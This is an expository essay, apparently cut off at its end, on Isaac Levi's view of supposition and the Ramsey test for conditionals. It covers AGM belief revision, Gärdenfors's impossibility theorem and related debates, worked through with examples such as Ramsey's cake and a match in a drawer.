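# Isaac Levi on the Ramsey test and reasoning from suppositions

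## What is it to suppose something for the sake of the argument?

To suppose something is to treat it as true for a while, without coming to believe it, in order to see what would follow. People do this when they plan, explain past events and test hypotheses, and they usually report the result in a conditional, a sentence of the form "if h, then g". Many philosophers hold that a conditional describes this world or other possible ones, and is true or false accordingly. Isaac Levi (1930–2018) held that a conditional has no truth value, and that someone who utters one expresses a judgement, made under a supposition, about what is possible.

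Levi taught at Columbia University from 1970. In *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, his co-author Teddy Seidenfeld places him in the pragmatist tradition of Peirce, James and Dewey. Levi set out his view of supposition at length in *For the Sake of the Argument* (1996). He recalls in the *Preface* (1996) that the book began with conversations with the philosopher André Fuhrmann at a congress in Uppsala in 1991, which led to a joint essay on some peculiarities of conditional reasoning when it involves induction. Around the same time, Levi and John Collins started a reading group at Columbia, where Collins argued that supposing and changing one's beliefs are operations with different structures. Levi was convinced that Collins's account of supposing was wrong.

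### Ramsey's cake

The modern discussion starts from a few lines in *General Propositions and Causality*, a 1929 manuscript by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey that R. B. Braithwaite prepared for publication after Ramsey's death. A man declines a piece of cake because he thinks it will upset his stomach, and we think he is wrong. In elementary logic, however, "if he eats the cake, he will be ill" means only that either he will not eat it or he will be ill. On that reading, he makes his belief true by not eating the cake, and nobody can fault him for holding it. Afterwards everyone knows that he did not eat the cake and was not ill. He still thinks that he would have been ill if he had eaten it, and we still think that he would not, yet, as Ramsey observed, we agree on all the facts.

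Philosophers derived what they call the Ramsey test from a footnote by Ramsey. The footnote describes two people who disagree about whether q will hold if p does, when neither is sure about p. Ramsey said they are "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and then debating q on that basis. They fix their degrees of belief in q given p, which become void if p turns out to be false. Ramsey wrote that for someone already certain that p is false, the question loses its meaning except as a question about "what follows from certain laws or hypotheses".

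This procedure is for people who are in doubt about p. People who already believe p don't need it, because they have nothing to add to their beliefs. The hard case is that of people who disbelieve p, as the man does the morning after.

Robert Stalnaker thought Ramsey had left that case out. Günther and Sisti (2022), in *Ramsey's conditionals*, call this a misinterpretation, because the end of the footnote deals with it expressly. They use the rest of the manuscript to reconstruct an account on which "if p then q" means that q can be inferred from p together with laws and facts that the context indicates. The laws are habits of inference of the form "If I meet an F, I shall regard it as a G". The man and his critics have different habits of this kind, so they can disagree about the cake while agreeing about what happened.

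Günther and Sisti read the text correctly, but appealing to facts "indicated by the context" doesn't settle which of his beliefs the man may keep when he imagines having eaten the cake. He cannot keep them all, because one of them is that he did not eat it.

Stalnaker (1968), in *A Theory of Conditionals*, tried to cover every case. He imagined a true-or-false opinion survey that includes the statement "If the Chinese enter the Vietnam war, the United States will use nuclear weapons." A respondent with no opinion about whether China will enter can do as Ramsey proposed, and one who expects China to enter doesn't have to change any beliefs. But a respondent who is sure that China will stay out would contradict herself if she simply added the if-clause, or antecedent, to her beliefs. Stalnaker therefore proposed a general method, which is to add the antecedent hypothetically, adjust other beliefs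 as consistency requires, and then consider whether the then-clause is true. He admitted that there is usually more than one way to adjust, but set this problem aside because he wanted the method only as a guide to something else.

Stalnaker wanted truth conditions for conditionals. He reasoned that if a conditional is a function of the propositions in its two clauses, its truth should not in general depend on anyone's attitude to them. So he replaced the stock of hypothetical beliefs with its "ontological analogue", a possible world. On his account, "If A, then B" is true exactly when B is true in a world where A is true and which otherwise differs as little as possible from the actual world. In the cake example, then, either the man or his critics are right about what happens in the nearest world where he eats it.

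Levi refused this step, and in *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test* (1988) he called it futile to try to reconcile those who treat conditionals as true or false objects of belief with those who treat them as appraisals of possibility relative to a changed stock of beliefs. Horacio Arló-Costa, a member of the Columbia reading group, later described Stalnaker's move as a change of theme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* (2007), since Ramsey thought that conditionals have exact acceptance conditions but no truth values. Even Günther and Sisti, who find Ramsey much closer to Stalnaker than most readers do, grant that believing a conditional, in Ramsey's sense, does not imply that it has a truth value. Levi therefore has good grounds for citing Ramsey in his support, but this does not make his view correct. Assessing it requires a more exact account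 of what a "stock of knowledge" is and how it changes.

### Corpora and how they change

Levi calls an agent's stock of knowledge a corpus, written K. It contains the sentences the agent fully believes and everything that follows logically from them. No real person believes all the consequences of her beliefs. As Sven Ove Hansson explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Levi answered that a corpus contains what the agent is committed to believing, and that people usually fall short of their commitments.

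Levi defines a corpus by its use in deliberation, not by how the agent acquired it. The agent uses it chiefly as a standard of serious possibility. A sentence is seriously possible for her if and only if her corpus does not contain the sentence's negation. Levi draws three conclusions from this in the *Introduction* (1996) to his book.

- The agent judges h true if and only if ¬h (not-h) is not a serious possibility.
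- She judges h false if and only if she judges ¬h true.
- The question hangs in suspense if and only if both h and ¬h are serious possibilities.

Suppose the man in Ramsey's story has a sister who shares his opinion of the cake but left the party early. Let h be "he ate the cake", g "he was ill that night" and r "cake of this kind always makes him ill". That evening her corpus contains r, and she suspends judgment about h and g.

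**Expansion**, K+h, adds h to K, along with all the consequences of the enlarged set. If a guest tells her that her brother ate the cake, she adds h without giving up any of her beliefs, and because she believes r, she also comes to believe g.

**Contraction**, K÷h, removes h from K, along with whatever else must go so that h no longer follows. Say that no guest called, and that in the morning her brother reports that he left the cake and slept well. Her corpus now contains r (such cake always makes him ill), ¬h (he ate none) and ¬g (he was not ill). If she wants to reopen the question whether he ate, removing ¬h is not enough, because r and ¬g together imply it. She must also give up r or ¬g, and logic does not determine which. Levi's rule is to lose as little informational value as possible, that is, to keep what matters most to her inquiries. A generalisation with explanatory uses normally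 has more informational value than a report about one night, so she would drop ¬g.

**Revision**, K*h, is a change of K that brings in h and, where possible, keeps the result consistent. Logicians usually define it by an equation that they have named after Levi:

K*h = (K÷¬h)+h

The sister removes ¬h, which also makes her give up ¬g. She keeps r and then adds h. In her revised corpus, her brother ate the cake and was ill. A guest on the other side of Ramsey's dispute, who never believed r, can remove ¬h and keep ¬g. After adding h, the guest has a corpus in which the brother ate the cake and was well.

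Levi treats r differently from Ramsey, who took general laws to be rules for judging. For Levi, a sentence that ascribes a disposition, such as the cake's tendency to upset the man's stomach, is true or false and can therefore belong to a corpus. On his view the sister and the guest do disagree about a fact, namely r, but the conditional that r helps to make acceptable has no truth value.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes, called AGM after their initials, in 1985. Four of its rules, or postulates, matter for the argument over the Ramsey test.

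| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Success | h ∈ K*h | After revision by h, the corpus contains h. |
| Consistency | If h is consistent, K*h is consistent | Revision leads to contradiction only if h is itself contradictory. |
| Preservation | If ¬h ∉ K, then K ⊆ K*h | If h is compatible with what the agent believes, revising by h costs her no beliefs. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K÷h)+h | Giving up h and then adding it back restores every original belief. |

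Preservation follows from a stronger AGM postulate, Vacuity, by which K*h equals K+h whenever K does not contain ¬h. Expansion removes nothing, so K*h then contains every belief in K. The sister's beliefs met this condition on the evening of the party, when she had no view on whether her brother ate.

Recovery is the most disputed of the four. Hansson describes a reader who comes to believe from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, and then finds out that the book is a novel. She gives up even the belief that Cleopatra had a child. Later a reliable source tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery then requires her to believe again that Cleopatra had both a son and a daughter, although her only ground for either belief was the novel. This objection is hard to answer if contraction is meant to describe how people should give up beliefs.

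### Believing and supposing

Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM) wrote about changes of belief, but a person can suppose something without changing her beliefs. The next morning, a friend might ask the sister what would have happened if her brother had eaten the cake. To answer, she supposes that he ate it (h) and reasons from a hypothetical corpus, while her real corpus stays the same.

Levi begins his book by noting that a supposition, like a state of full belief, sorts sentences into those judged true, those judged false and those in suspense. Given her full beliefs, the sister judges it false that her brother ate and false that he was ill, but under the supposition she judges both true. In either case she may be in suspense about who baked the cake. Levi argues that a sense of reality therefore takes more than the ability to tell the true from the false and the undecided, because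 a person absorbed in a fiction can do that too. She must also keep track of which judgments rest on what she believes and which on what she has supposed.

Her full beliefs, unlike her suppositions, settle which possibilities count when she decides what to do. If she believed that her brother had been ill, she might ring him to ask how he was, but merely supposing it gives her no reason to ring.

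Supposing something also differs from taking in news with respect to Success, the rule that an agent who revises by h ends up accepting h. Some theorists reject Success as a rule for taking in news, because an agent may sensibly refuse to believe something incredible. But an agent who supposes h always accepts h for the sake of the argument. Arló-Costa therefore treats the corresponding principle, "if h, then h", as part of what a conditional is.

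Levi's main reason for distinguishing belief from supposition concerns error. Full belief in his sense is certainty, so while the sister fully believes ¬h, there is no serious possibility for her that ¬h is false. Seidenfeld stresses that for Levi a full belief is also corrigible, since an agent can acquire good reasons to stop holding it. But as long as the sister fully believes ¬h, she must judge any proposed change to her beliefs in the light of ¬h, and so must judge h to be false. If she cares about avoiding error and replaces ¬h with h, she deliberately adds to her corpus a sentence that she judges to be an error.

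The objection does not apply to the other operations. When an agent expands by a sentence on which she has suspended judgment, she risks error but may avoid it. When she contracts, she adds nothing and so imports no error. She does lose information that she regards as true, but Levi thinks there are sometimes good reasons to accept losing it. In an example of Seidenfeld's, two inquirers who contradict each other may both suspend judgment out of respect for each other's opinion, and then look for evidence. Levi concludes that every legitimate change of belief must break down into contractions and expansions, each with its own justification. An agent can therefore go from believing ¬h to believing h only by first suspending judgment on h.

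Levi knew that this was contentious. He read Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend as holding that some changes of scientific theory cannot pass through neutral ground, because there is none. He also allowed for an exception. If the sister habitually trusts photographs and finds one of her brother eating the cake, h may enter her corpus while ¬h is still there. She did not choose the contradiction, but she has to repair it. Levi thought that she should end up with the beliefs she would have had if she had first opened her mind about ¬h and then looked at the photograph.

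The sister can still suppose h, because doing so adds nothing to her real corpus. She goes on believing ¬h and discards the hypothetical corpus when the argument is over. So she imports no error, and she needs no reason to doubt ¬h, though she would need one to really give it up.

In 1988 Levi modelled supposing on deliberate, legitimate changes of belief. The supposer first removes ¬h, losing as little informational value as possible, and then adds h. In Stalnaker's recipe she adds h first and then repairs the contradiction. The order of the steps matters little, since Levi held that both procedures ought to lead to the same corpus. The assumption that hypothetical changes should follow the pattern of real ones matters much more. The argument about error does not establish this assumption, because a supposer runs no risk of error whichever pattern she follows.

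## How does Levi's version of the Ramsey test work?

In Levi's test, an agent changes her corpus hypothetically, as the if-clause directs, and then checks whether the changed corpus contains the then-clause. Let h and g be sentences without conditionals or modal words, and let K be consistent. The test that Levi gave in 1988 has two parts:

- "If h, then g" is acceptable to the agent if and only if g ∈ K*h.
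- "It is not the case that if h, then g" is acceptable to her if and only if g ∉ K*h.

Both parts concern serious possibility. If K*h contains g, then ¬g is not a serious possibility under the supposition, and the agent can say that g *would* be true. If K*h does not contain g, then ¬g is a serious possibility, and she can say that g *might* be false. So an agent who denies "if h, g would be true" accepts "if h, g might be false".

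Suppose the sister from Ramsey's story has a coin she thinks is fair, and no opinion about whether anyone will toss it. When she adds the supposition that someone tosses it to her corpus, heads and tails both remain possible. She therefore rejects both "if someone tosses it, it will land heads" and "if someone tosses it, it will land tails". On Stalnaker's account one of the two is true, because the coin lands one way or the other in the nearest world where someone tosses it.

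Under the test, she also cannot suspend judgment about a conditional, since K*h either contains g or does not. Arló-Costa notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this would be strange if conditionals were true or false, but is less of a problem if they are not.

### Undecided and disbelieved suppositions

If K contains neither h nor ¬h, supposing h just means expanding K by h, so K*h is K+h. Ramsey described this case, and the sister was in this situation on the evening of the party.

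If K contains ¬h, she has to remove it first. For example, suppose she believes that a match in her kitchen drawer is dry and unlit, that nobody has struck it, and that a dry match lights when someone strikes it. To judge what would have happened if someone had struck the match, she removes "nobody struck it". But "dry", "unlit" and the law about dry matches together imply it, so she must also remove at least one of them.

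| She also gives up | After adding "someone struck it" she has | She accepts "If someone had struck it, ..." |
|---|---|---|
| "It is unlit" | struck, dry, the law, and so lit | "... it would have lit" |
| "It is dry" | struck, unlit, the law, and so damp | "... it would have been damp" |
| The law | struck, dry, unlit | "... it would have stayed unlit" |

Most people would accept the conditional in the first row, but logic alone gives no reason to prefer it. Nelson Goodman met the same difficulty in the 1950s. He let a reasoner combine the if-clause with any true sentence that would not be false if the if-clause were true. As Arló-Costa points out, this explains conditionals using other conditionals. Levi avoids this circularity by ranking the sister's options by informational value, which she is supposed to be able to judge without first consulting any conditionals.

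### Measuring what a contraction costs

Probability cannot guide her choice, because she gives probability 1 to everything in her corpus. The wish to avoid error cannot guide it either, because contraction introduces no error. *The value of truth and the value of information* (2006) points out that in Levi's epistemology, truth and information both guide inductive expansion, but only information guides contraction.

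*A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga 2003) explains how informational value is measured. Each corpus K′ to which the agent could retreat receives a number M(K′) between 0 and 1, and its informational value is 1 − M(K′). The main formal requirement is that a larger corpus never has less value than a smaller one it includes. The agent picks the corpus with the highest value, and if several tie, she keeps only what they have in common.

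The rule for ties creates a difficulty. Suppose the sister would lose the same informational value by giving up "dry" as by giving up "unlit". The rule requires her to give up both, but on this measure she will usually lose more value that way than by giving up either one. In *A Complete Characterization of a Notion of Contraction Based on Information-Value*, Arló-Costa and Levi therefore use a "damped" measure, on which the common part of two options has the lower of their two values. When the options tie, keeping only the common part then loses no extra value, so the sister can suspend judgment on both sentences and say that the match might have lit and might have been damp.

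In its full form, this rule has the awkward consequence that, for any two beliefs the agent is able to give up, giving up at least one of them means giving up the other too, even if the two are unrelated. Arló-Costa and Levi admit that apparent counterexamples are easy to find. They answer that an agent gives up beliefs in the course of a particular inquiry, and that her options are limited to those that bear on it. This makes the problem less serious, but a lot then depends on how one decides what the inquiry is about.

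In the match example, keeping the law is the easiest to defend, because the law explains so much else. It is harder to see why the belief that the match was dry should have more informational value than the belief that it was unlit. In a note to the 1988 paper, Levi allowed context to restrict which beliefs an agent may give up, and credited the grammarian V. H. Dudman with showing how tense does this. On Dudman's account, the verb in the if-clause fixes a "crossover point", and the agent keeps her beliefs about events up to and including that point. She minimises the loss of informational value only among her other beliefs. If the question is what would have happened if someone had struck the match at noon, the sister has to keep her belief that it was dry at noon, but she may give up her belief that it was unlit a moment later.

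Other cases are harder. Tamminga objects that Levi never explains how an agent arrives at the numbers. Levi mentions explanatory power, simplicity and precision, but he doesn't say how to weigh them against one another. He himself called the assumption of a single measure M "excessively unrealistic".

Tamminga presses the objection with an example from Pavel Tichý. Jones always wears his hat in bad weather, and in fine weather he wears it or leaves it at home at random. Today the weather is bad and he is wearing it. Hardly anyone would accept "If the weather were fine, Jones would be wearing his hat". Levi's test rejects it only if an agent who gives up "the weather is bad" also gives up "Jones is wearing his hat". Logic does not require this, because Jones sometimes wears his hat on fine days. Nor does tense, since a rule about which beliefs she must keep never requires her to drop one.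 So she must judge that the belief about the hat is worth nothing once she has given up the belief about the weather. She could defend this by saying that only the weather explained the hat. But if her real reason is that she would otherwise have to accept a bad conditional, her reasoning is circular in the way Goodman described.

### Suppositions the agent already believes

In the 1988 paper, K*h is K itself when an agent already believes h. She therefore accepts "if h, then g" for every g she believes. Suppose the sister has watched someone toss her coin and seen it land heads. She must then accept "if someone tossed the coin, it would land heads", although she thinks the coin is fair and landed heads by luck.

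In the 1996 book, Levi preferred a different operation, Ramsey revision, which Tamminga gives as:

((K÷¬h)÷h)+h

The agent removes ¬h if she believes it, removes h if she believes that, and then adds h. A consistent corpus contains at most one of the two, so she removes at most one. If she disbelieves h or is undecided about it, the results are the same as before. If she already believes h, she first pretends to be in doubt about it and then adds it back. So before she adds h, she is always in the position of Ramsey's two disputants, who were "both in doubt as to p".

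There are three possibilities for the coin: someone tossed it and it landed heads, someone tossed it and it landed tails, or nobody tossed it. The sister's corpus allows only the first. To doubt the toss, she must also allow the third, and she then gives up her belief that the coin landed heads, because a coin that nobody tossed has not landed. She can make this change in two ways.

- She lets in only the possibility that nobody tossed it. She still believes that either nobody tossed it or it landed heads, so when she adds the toss back, "heads" returns.
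- She lets in tails as well. When she adds the toss back, she is left in suspense between heads and tails.

Recovery requires the first way, which keeps more information. Levi's rule allows the second, because a larger corpus need not be more valuable than a smaller one. The extra sentence in the larger corpus is "either nobody tossed it or it landed heads". The sister believed this only because she believed that the coin landed heads, and by itself it explains nothing. If she gives it no value, the two options tie, and she keeps what they have in common, which is the second corpus. She can then say, supposing the coin was tossed, that it might have landed tails.

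This treatment works only if Recovery fails. Recovery is the principle that (K÷h)+h contains everything in K. If the agent already believes h, (K÷h)+h also contains nothing beyond K, because K÷h is part of K and h is in K. So if Recovery held, Ramsey revision would return K itself in these cases, and feigning doubt would be pointless.

Whether Recovery holds makes no difference when the supposition h is disbelieved. In that case, Recovery would require K÷¬h to keep "h or x" for every x in K, but h entails all these sentences, so the agent has them anyway after adding h.

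Rejecting Recovery changes the logic of conditionals, since someone who believes both h and g is no longer committed to "if h, then g". Stalnaker and David Lewis accept that commitment, because no other world is as similar to the actual world as the actual world itself. Levi also has to limit Preservation. As Arló-Costa explains, an agent who is undecided about h loses no beliefs by supposing it, but one who already believes h may lose some. The verdict on the coin is a good reason to accept these consequences, since a single lucky toss is poor support for a claim about what would happen if the coin were tossed.

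### The dispute over Recovery

Levi also argued against Recovery with a medical example, which Tamminga quotes. An inquirer believes that Jones was HIV positive, received a drug treatment and later tested negative. She then gives up the belief that he received the treatment, and with it the belief that he tested negative, but she still believes that he was positive at first. If she later learns that he did receive the treatment, Levi says she should believe again that he tested negative only if she was firmly convinced from the start that the drug always eliminates the virus. If she thought it worked in fewer than 100% of cases, regaining the belief about the treatment does not bring back the belief about the test.

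David Makinson, who co-developed AGM, replied that such counterexamples add to the corpus a record of which beliefs justify which. We expect the inquirer to give up the belief in the negative test because we imagine that it was based on the treatment. A logically closed set of sentences contains no such record, and Makinson holds that Recovery is still appropriate for such a set when nothing is added to it.

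This is a fair defence of AGM as a theory of bare sets, but it has less force against Levi. He never thought that a corpus alone determines how an agent should contract it, and he always added a measure of informational value. This measure does not record where beliefs came from. The example depends on how firmly the inquirer holds a generalisation about the drug. Makinson is right that the examples rely on something besides the corpus, but Levi had openly identified it as informational value.

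Contraction can still follow rules without Recovery. Hansson and Olsson (1995), in *Levi Contractions and AGM Contractions*, proved that Levi's operation satisfies both supplementary AGM postulates for contraction, as long as larger corpora never have less informational value. They concluded that the operation is well behaved without Recovery. Fermé (1998), in *On the Logic of Theory Change*, constructed further operations that violate Recovery but are meant to keep changes minimal.

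### Supposing from shared ground

Levi also described a consensus-based test, in which the agent starts from what the parties to a conversation agree on instead of from her own corpus. Suppose the sister and a friend are both looking at the unlit match. Both accept the law, but the friend doesn't know whether the match is dry or whether anyone has struck it. The sister's beliefs about these two matters are left out of the starting point because the friend doesn't share them. When they add "someone struck it", they can infer "it was damp" from the law and the fact that the match is unlit. They can agree on "If someone struck it, it was damp", while the sister, starting from her own corpus, still accepts "If someone had struck it, it would have lit".

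The two sentences differ in grammatical mood, and many philosophers hold that indicative and subjunctive conditionals need separate theories. Levi claimed that versions of the Ramsey test cover both. But according to Arló-Costa, he followed Dudman on grammar and denied that supposing from shared ground matches the English indicative exactly. A speaker's choice of mood is therefore only a rough guide to the corpus she is reasoning from.

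### Adding an inductive step

The plain test accepts a conditional only if its consequent follows deductively from the changed corpus. People often accept conditionals on weaker grounds, for example that a patient will recover if she takes a drug that usually works. In *Undercutting and the Ramsey test for conditionals*, Fuhrmann and Levi (1994) argue that an important class of conditionals requires an inductive extension of the test.

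The extension uses a rule that Levi had devised for forming new beliefs. The agent first supposes h. She then lists the possible answers to a question, exactly one of which must be true according to her hypothetical corpus. Each answer g has a credence Q(g), which is how probable she takes it to be under the supposition. It also has a number M(g), which measures the information she would gain by rejecting it. The values of M add up to 1, as the credences do. A further number q, greater than 0 and at most 1, represents how much risk of error she will accept for the sake of information. She rejects g if and only if:

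Q(g) < q·M(g)

The agent then adds to the hypothetical corpus the claim that the true answer is among those she has not rejected. Levi called q an index of caution, but Tamminga's "degree of boldness" is the better name, because an agent with a higher q rejects more answers. Even the boldest agent cannot reject every answer, because adding up the inequalities would then give 1 < q, and q is never more than 1.

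Say that the sister has another match. She has only statistics about the box it came from, with no law to apply to the match, and she has no opinion about whether anyone will strike it. She supposes that someone does, and gives credence 0.90 to its burning steadily, 0.08 to its flaring up and going out, and 0.02 to its not lighting at all. If M is 1/3 for each answer and q is 0.3, she rejects every answer with a credence below 0.1. That leaves only the first, so she accepts "if someone strikes it, it will burn steadily".

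Now she also supposes that there is a draught, which she had thought unlikely. Her credences under the two suppositions together are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. None is below 0.1, so she rejects nothing and no longer concludes that the match will burn steadily. A bolder agent with a q of 1 would have a threshold of 1/3 and would still accept steady burning, on a credence of only 0.5. The extended test therefore gives definite answers only once the agent has chosen values for M and q, and Tamminga's question about where the numbers come from applies here too.

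Logicians call reasoning nonmonotonic if adding a premise can mean that a conclusion no longer follows. This can also happen with the plain test, but for a different reason. The sister accepts that the first match would have lit if someone had struck it, but not that it would have lit if someone had soaked it and then struck it. The longer supposition conflicts with her belief that the match is dry, and once she gives up that belief, she can no longer derive the conclusion.

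The draught, by contrast, contradicts nothing she believes. Her corpus after both suppositions still contains everything it did after the first, so under the plain test she could not have lost any conclusions. She loses one here because she had reached it by induction and her credences have changed.

For this reason Fuhrmann and Levi warn against assuming that principles that hold for plain conditionals also hold for all nonmonotonic reasoning. Inductive conditionals violate some of these principles, so a logic that imposes all of them cannot be interpreted inductively. Arló-Costa reports that inference in Levi's inductive models obeys little besides a rule called Cut: if c follows from a, and b follows from a and c together, then b follows from a.

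## Does Gärdenfors's impossibility theorem refute the test?

Peter Gärdenfors, one of the three founders of AGM, proved in 1986 that a version of the Ramsey test conflicts with rules for changing beliefs that he had helped to formulate. He concluded that anyone who explains conditionals by changes of belief must give up either the test or Preservation, the rule that revising one's beliefs to include something compatible with them removes none of them. Levi replied in 1988 that Gärdenfors had made another assumption, which should be given up instead.

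Gärdenfors's version of the test is:

"If h, then g" ∈ K if and only if g ∈ K*h

The right-hand side is the same as in Levi's test. On the left-hand side, Levi says only that the conditional is acceptable to an agent whose corpus is K, whereas Gärdenfors puts the conditional into K, alongside the agent's ordinary beliefs. This is natural for anyone who thinks that conditionals are true or false, because K is supposed to contain everything the agent believes to be true. It also suited Gärdenfors's project of recovering Lewis's logic of conditionals from rules of belief change, without possible worlds.

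### The proof

Gärdenfors's test implies a principle called Monotonicity:

If K ⊆ H, then K*h ⊆ H*h

To see why, suppose that g is in K*h. By the test, "if h, then g" is in K. It is therefore also in H, which includes K, so by the test again g is in H*h. So if one agent believes everything that another believes, this must still be true after both suppose h.

Now suppose the rest of the cake is gone the morning after the party. The sister is sure that at most one person took it, and she cannot rule out Anna (a), Ben (b) or Dora (d). The following argument, slightly rearranged from Arló-Costa's proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares three things she might learn.

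1. She learns "a or b". She still cannot rule out "b or d", because Ben may have taken the cake. If she supposes "b or d", Preservation requires her to keep "a or b". Only Ben fits both descriptions, so she infers b.
2. She learns "a or d" instead. If she supposes "b or d", she infers d in the same way.
3. She learns a instead. Since a implies both "a or b" and "a or d", her corpus now includes everything in each of the other two. By Monotonicity, if she supposes "b or d", she must infer both b and d. These contradict each other, although "b or d" is consistent, so the result violates Consistency.

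The same contradiction arises for anyone who has three mutually exclusive possibilities open, so the rules can hold together only in trivial cases.

Monotonicity seems to be the source of the problem. If the sister has learned only that Anna or Ben took the cake, she accepts "if it was Ben or Dora, it was Ben". Once she knows it was Anna, she can suppose "it was Ben or Dora" only by giving up that belief. She must then also give up "it was Anna or Ben" or "it was Anna or Dora", since together they imply that it was Anna. Unless she has some reason to keep "it was Anna or Ben", she no longer accepts the conditional, even though she has only gained information.

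She may sometimes have such a reason. In *Preservation, Commutativity and Modus Ponens*, Chandler considers a prize hidden in one of three urns. Someone who hears that it is in urn A or urn B, and later that it is in A, can sensibly go on thinking that if it is not in A, it is in B. Monotonicity requires them to accept both this conditional and "if it is not in A, it is in C", which nobody can sensibly do.

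### Keeping conditionals out of the corpus

Levi allows only sentences without conditionals or modal words into K. Arló-Costa uses "support set", written s(K), for the larger set containing K, the conditionals and negated conditionals that K makes acceptable, and everything that follows logically from these. The proof of Monotonicity then fails, because H can include K without supporting every conditional that K supports. "If it was Ben or Dora, it was Ben" is in the sister's support set after she learns "a or b", but may be missing after she learns a. Preservation still applies to K, and the support set changes only because K does.

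Levi had a separate argument for this, which doesn't mention conditionals. Without it, he could seem to be avoiding a contradiction by banning the sentences that produce it. Suppose the sister is undecided about h, "he ate the cake". Then ¬h is a serious possibility for her, and she accepts "possibly not h". Suppose also that this sentence belongs to her corpus. When she learns h, ¬h is no longer a serious possibility, so she has to give up "possibly not h" and accept its negation. But h was compatible with all her ordinary beliefs, so Preservation requires her to keep "possibly not h".

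Levi points out a problem with rescuing Preservation by saying that h was incompatible with her corpus because the corpus contained "possibly not h". In this sense, only what she already accepts is compatible with her corpus, so Preservation would never apply to anything new.

If Levi is right, giving up the Ramsey test doesn't help, because the clash arises without it. To avoid the clash while keeping possibility judgements in the corpus, one would have to deny that an agent's corpus determines what is seriously possible for her. Levi thought this would leave no clear account of what a corpus is for. Gärdenfors escaped the problem only because he had no rule for accepting negated conditionals, and so left it open whether an agent accepts "possibly g" when g is compatible with everything she believes. Levi admitted that his argument assumes more than Gärdenfors's does. But the extra assumption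 is modest, since someone who has no idea whether her brother ate the cake can surely say that he may have.

### Why the shift involves no error

Levi needs a further step to show that possibility judgements are neither true nor false, and he bases it on his rule against deliberately importing error. When the sister learns h, she replaces "possibly not h" with its negation. If these sentences had truth values that mattered to her inquiry, she would be replacing something she judges true with something she judges false. Even believing a guest who tells her what her brother ate would then break the rule. If the sentences have no truth values, she only adds h to K, and the change in her support set introduces no error.

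In *Modality without Modal Ontology*, Levi (1996) argues that an inquirer who wants valuable, error-free information must be able to classify states of full belief as error free or erroneous, and as stronger or weaker. If a state is free of error, so is every weaker one. Ordinary corpora meet this condition, because if K+h contains no falsehood, neither does K. Support sets do not, because s(K) contains "possibly not h" and s(K+h) contains its negation.

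Levi holds that "possibly not h" expresses the speaker's attitude without reporting it. Someone might object that it is a report, true before she learns h and false afterwards. Levi agrees that "¬h is possible according to the sister this evening" has a truth value, but he doesn't think "possibly not h" means the same thing. His view fits ordinary disagreement. If one guest says "maybe he didn't eat it" and another says "he must have", they disagree, even though both would be right if they were only reporting their own states of mind.

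A realist might say instead that the sentence describes an objective possibility. Levi answers that an agent could then be unsure whether something is objectively possible, and both answers would be serious possibilities for her. So the realist needs judgements of serious possibility too. This is a good argument that some modal judgements have no truth value, but it doesn't show that every conditional lacks one. A follower of Lewis can accept the argument and still think that "if he had eaten the cake, he would have been ill" describes other possible worlds. Levi's only reply was that he had seen no useful theory that needed such objective possibilities.

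### A weaker rule and a different kind of change

Levi's later operation, Ramsey revision, guarantees Preservation only for an agent who is undecided about what she supposes. Arló-Costa and Levi proved in 1996 that even this weaker rule is incompatible with Gärdenfors's test, as Arló-Costa reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

Ramsey's cake example shows why. Imagine a guest who has no opinion about whether the man ate the cake, whether he was ill, or whether eating it would make him ill. If she learns "he didn't eat it or he was ill", she is still undecided whether he ate it. If she then supposes that he did, she infers that he was ill, so by Gärdenfors's test "if he ate it, he was ill" belongs to her corpus. But "he didn't eat it" implies "he didn't eat it or he was ill". So if she learns only that he didn't eat it, her corpus must also contain the conditional, and by the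 same reasoning it must contain "if he ate it, he was not ill". This brings back the reading Ramsey's example was meant to discredit, on which the man makes his conditional true by not eating the cake.

Arló-Costa and Levi also found that Gärdenfors's test produces Lewis's logic when it is combined with a kind of belief change called update, rather than with AGM revision. The computer scientists Katsuno and Mendelzon described update in 1991. An agent who updates on h considers each possible world compatible with her beliefs separately, changes it as little as necessary to make h true, and then believes whatever holds in all the resulting worlds.

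Suppose the sister knows that either the hall lamp or the porch lamp is on, but not both. If she finds out that the hall lamp is on, she should conclude that the porch lamp is off, as AGM requires. Under update, a world where the hall lamp is already on stays as it is, but a world where only the porch lamp is on becomes one where both are on, so she draws no conclusion about the porch lamp. This is right if someone switches on the hall lamp, but wrong if she merely finds out that it is on. Update satisfies Monotonicity but not Preservation, and it is closely related to imaging, Lewis's method for moving probability between worlds. A defender of Lewis's logic can therefore keep Gärdenfors's test, but must give up Ramsey's procedure for people who are in doubt.

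### Conditionals inside conditionals

Gärdenfors wanted conditionals in the corpus so that his test would also apply when h or g is itself a conditional. Levi's test applies only to sentences without conditionals. The philosopher L. J. Cohen had complained about a similar limitation in Levi's work in 1981. Levi wrote that he had "always been mystified" that serious authors thought the problem so important, but he tried to answer it. He suggested that an if-clause is an instruction for changing K, and that the instruction need not always be to add a sentence.

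The simplest case is "if h were possible, g would be true". The agent removes ¬h from K, adds nothing, and checks whether g is in K÷¬h. For example, when the sister reopened the question of whether her brother ate the cake, she also gave up her belief that he was not ill, so she can say, "if it were possible that he ate the cake, he might have been ill".

To evaluate "if h, then if g, f", a person supposes h, then g, and checks whether the resulting beliefs include f. Supposing g may force her to give up h. Levi therefore distinguishes two kinds of nested conditional, one that allows her to give up h and one that requires her to keep it. If she must keep h, the sentence is acceptable exactly when "if h and g, then f" is, as the philosopher Vann McGee had proposed.

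This distinction bears on McGee's counterexample to modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if h, then g" and h to g. Chandler quotes the example. Polls before the 1980 American election put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe these two sentences:

- If a Republican wins the election, then if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will.
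- A Republican will win the election.

But they had no reason to believe "if Reagan doesn't win, Anderson will", since Carter was far ahead of Anderson.

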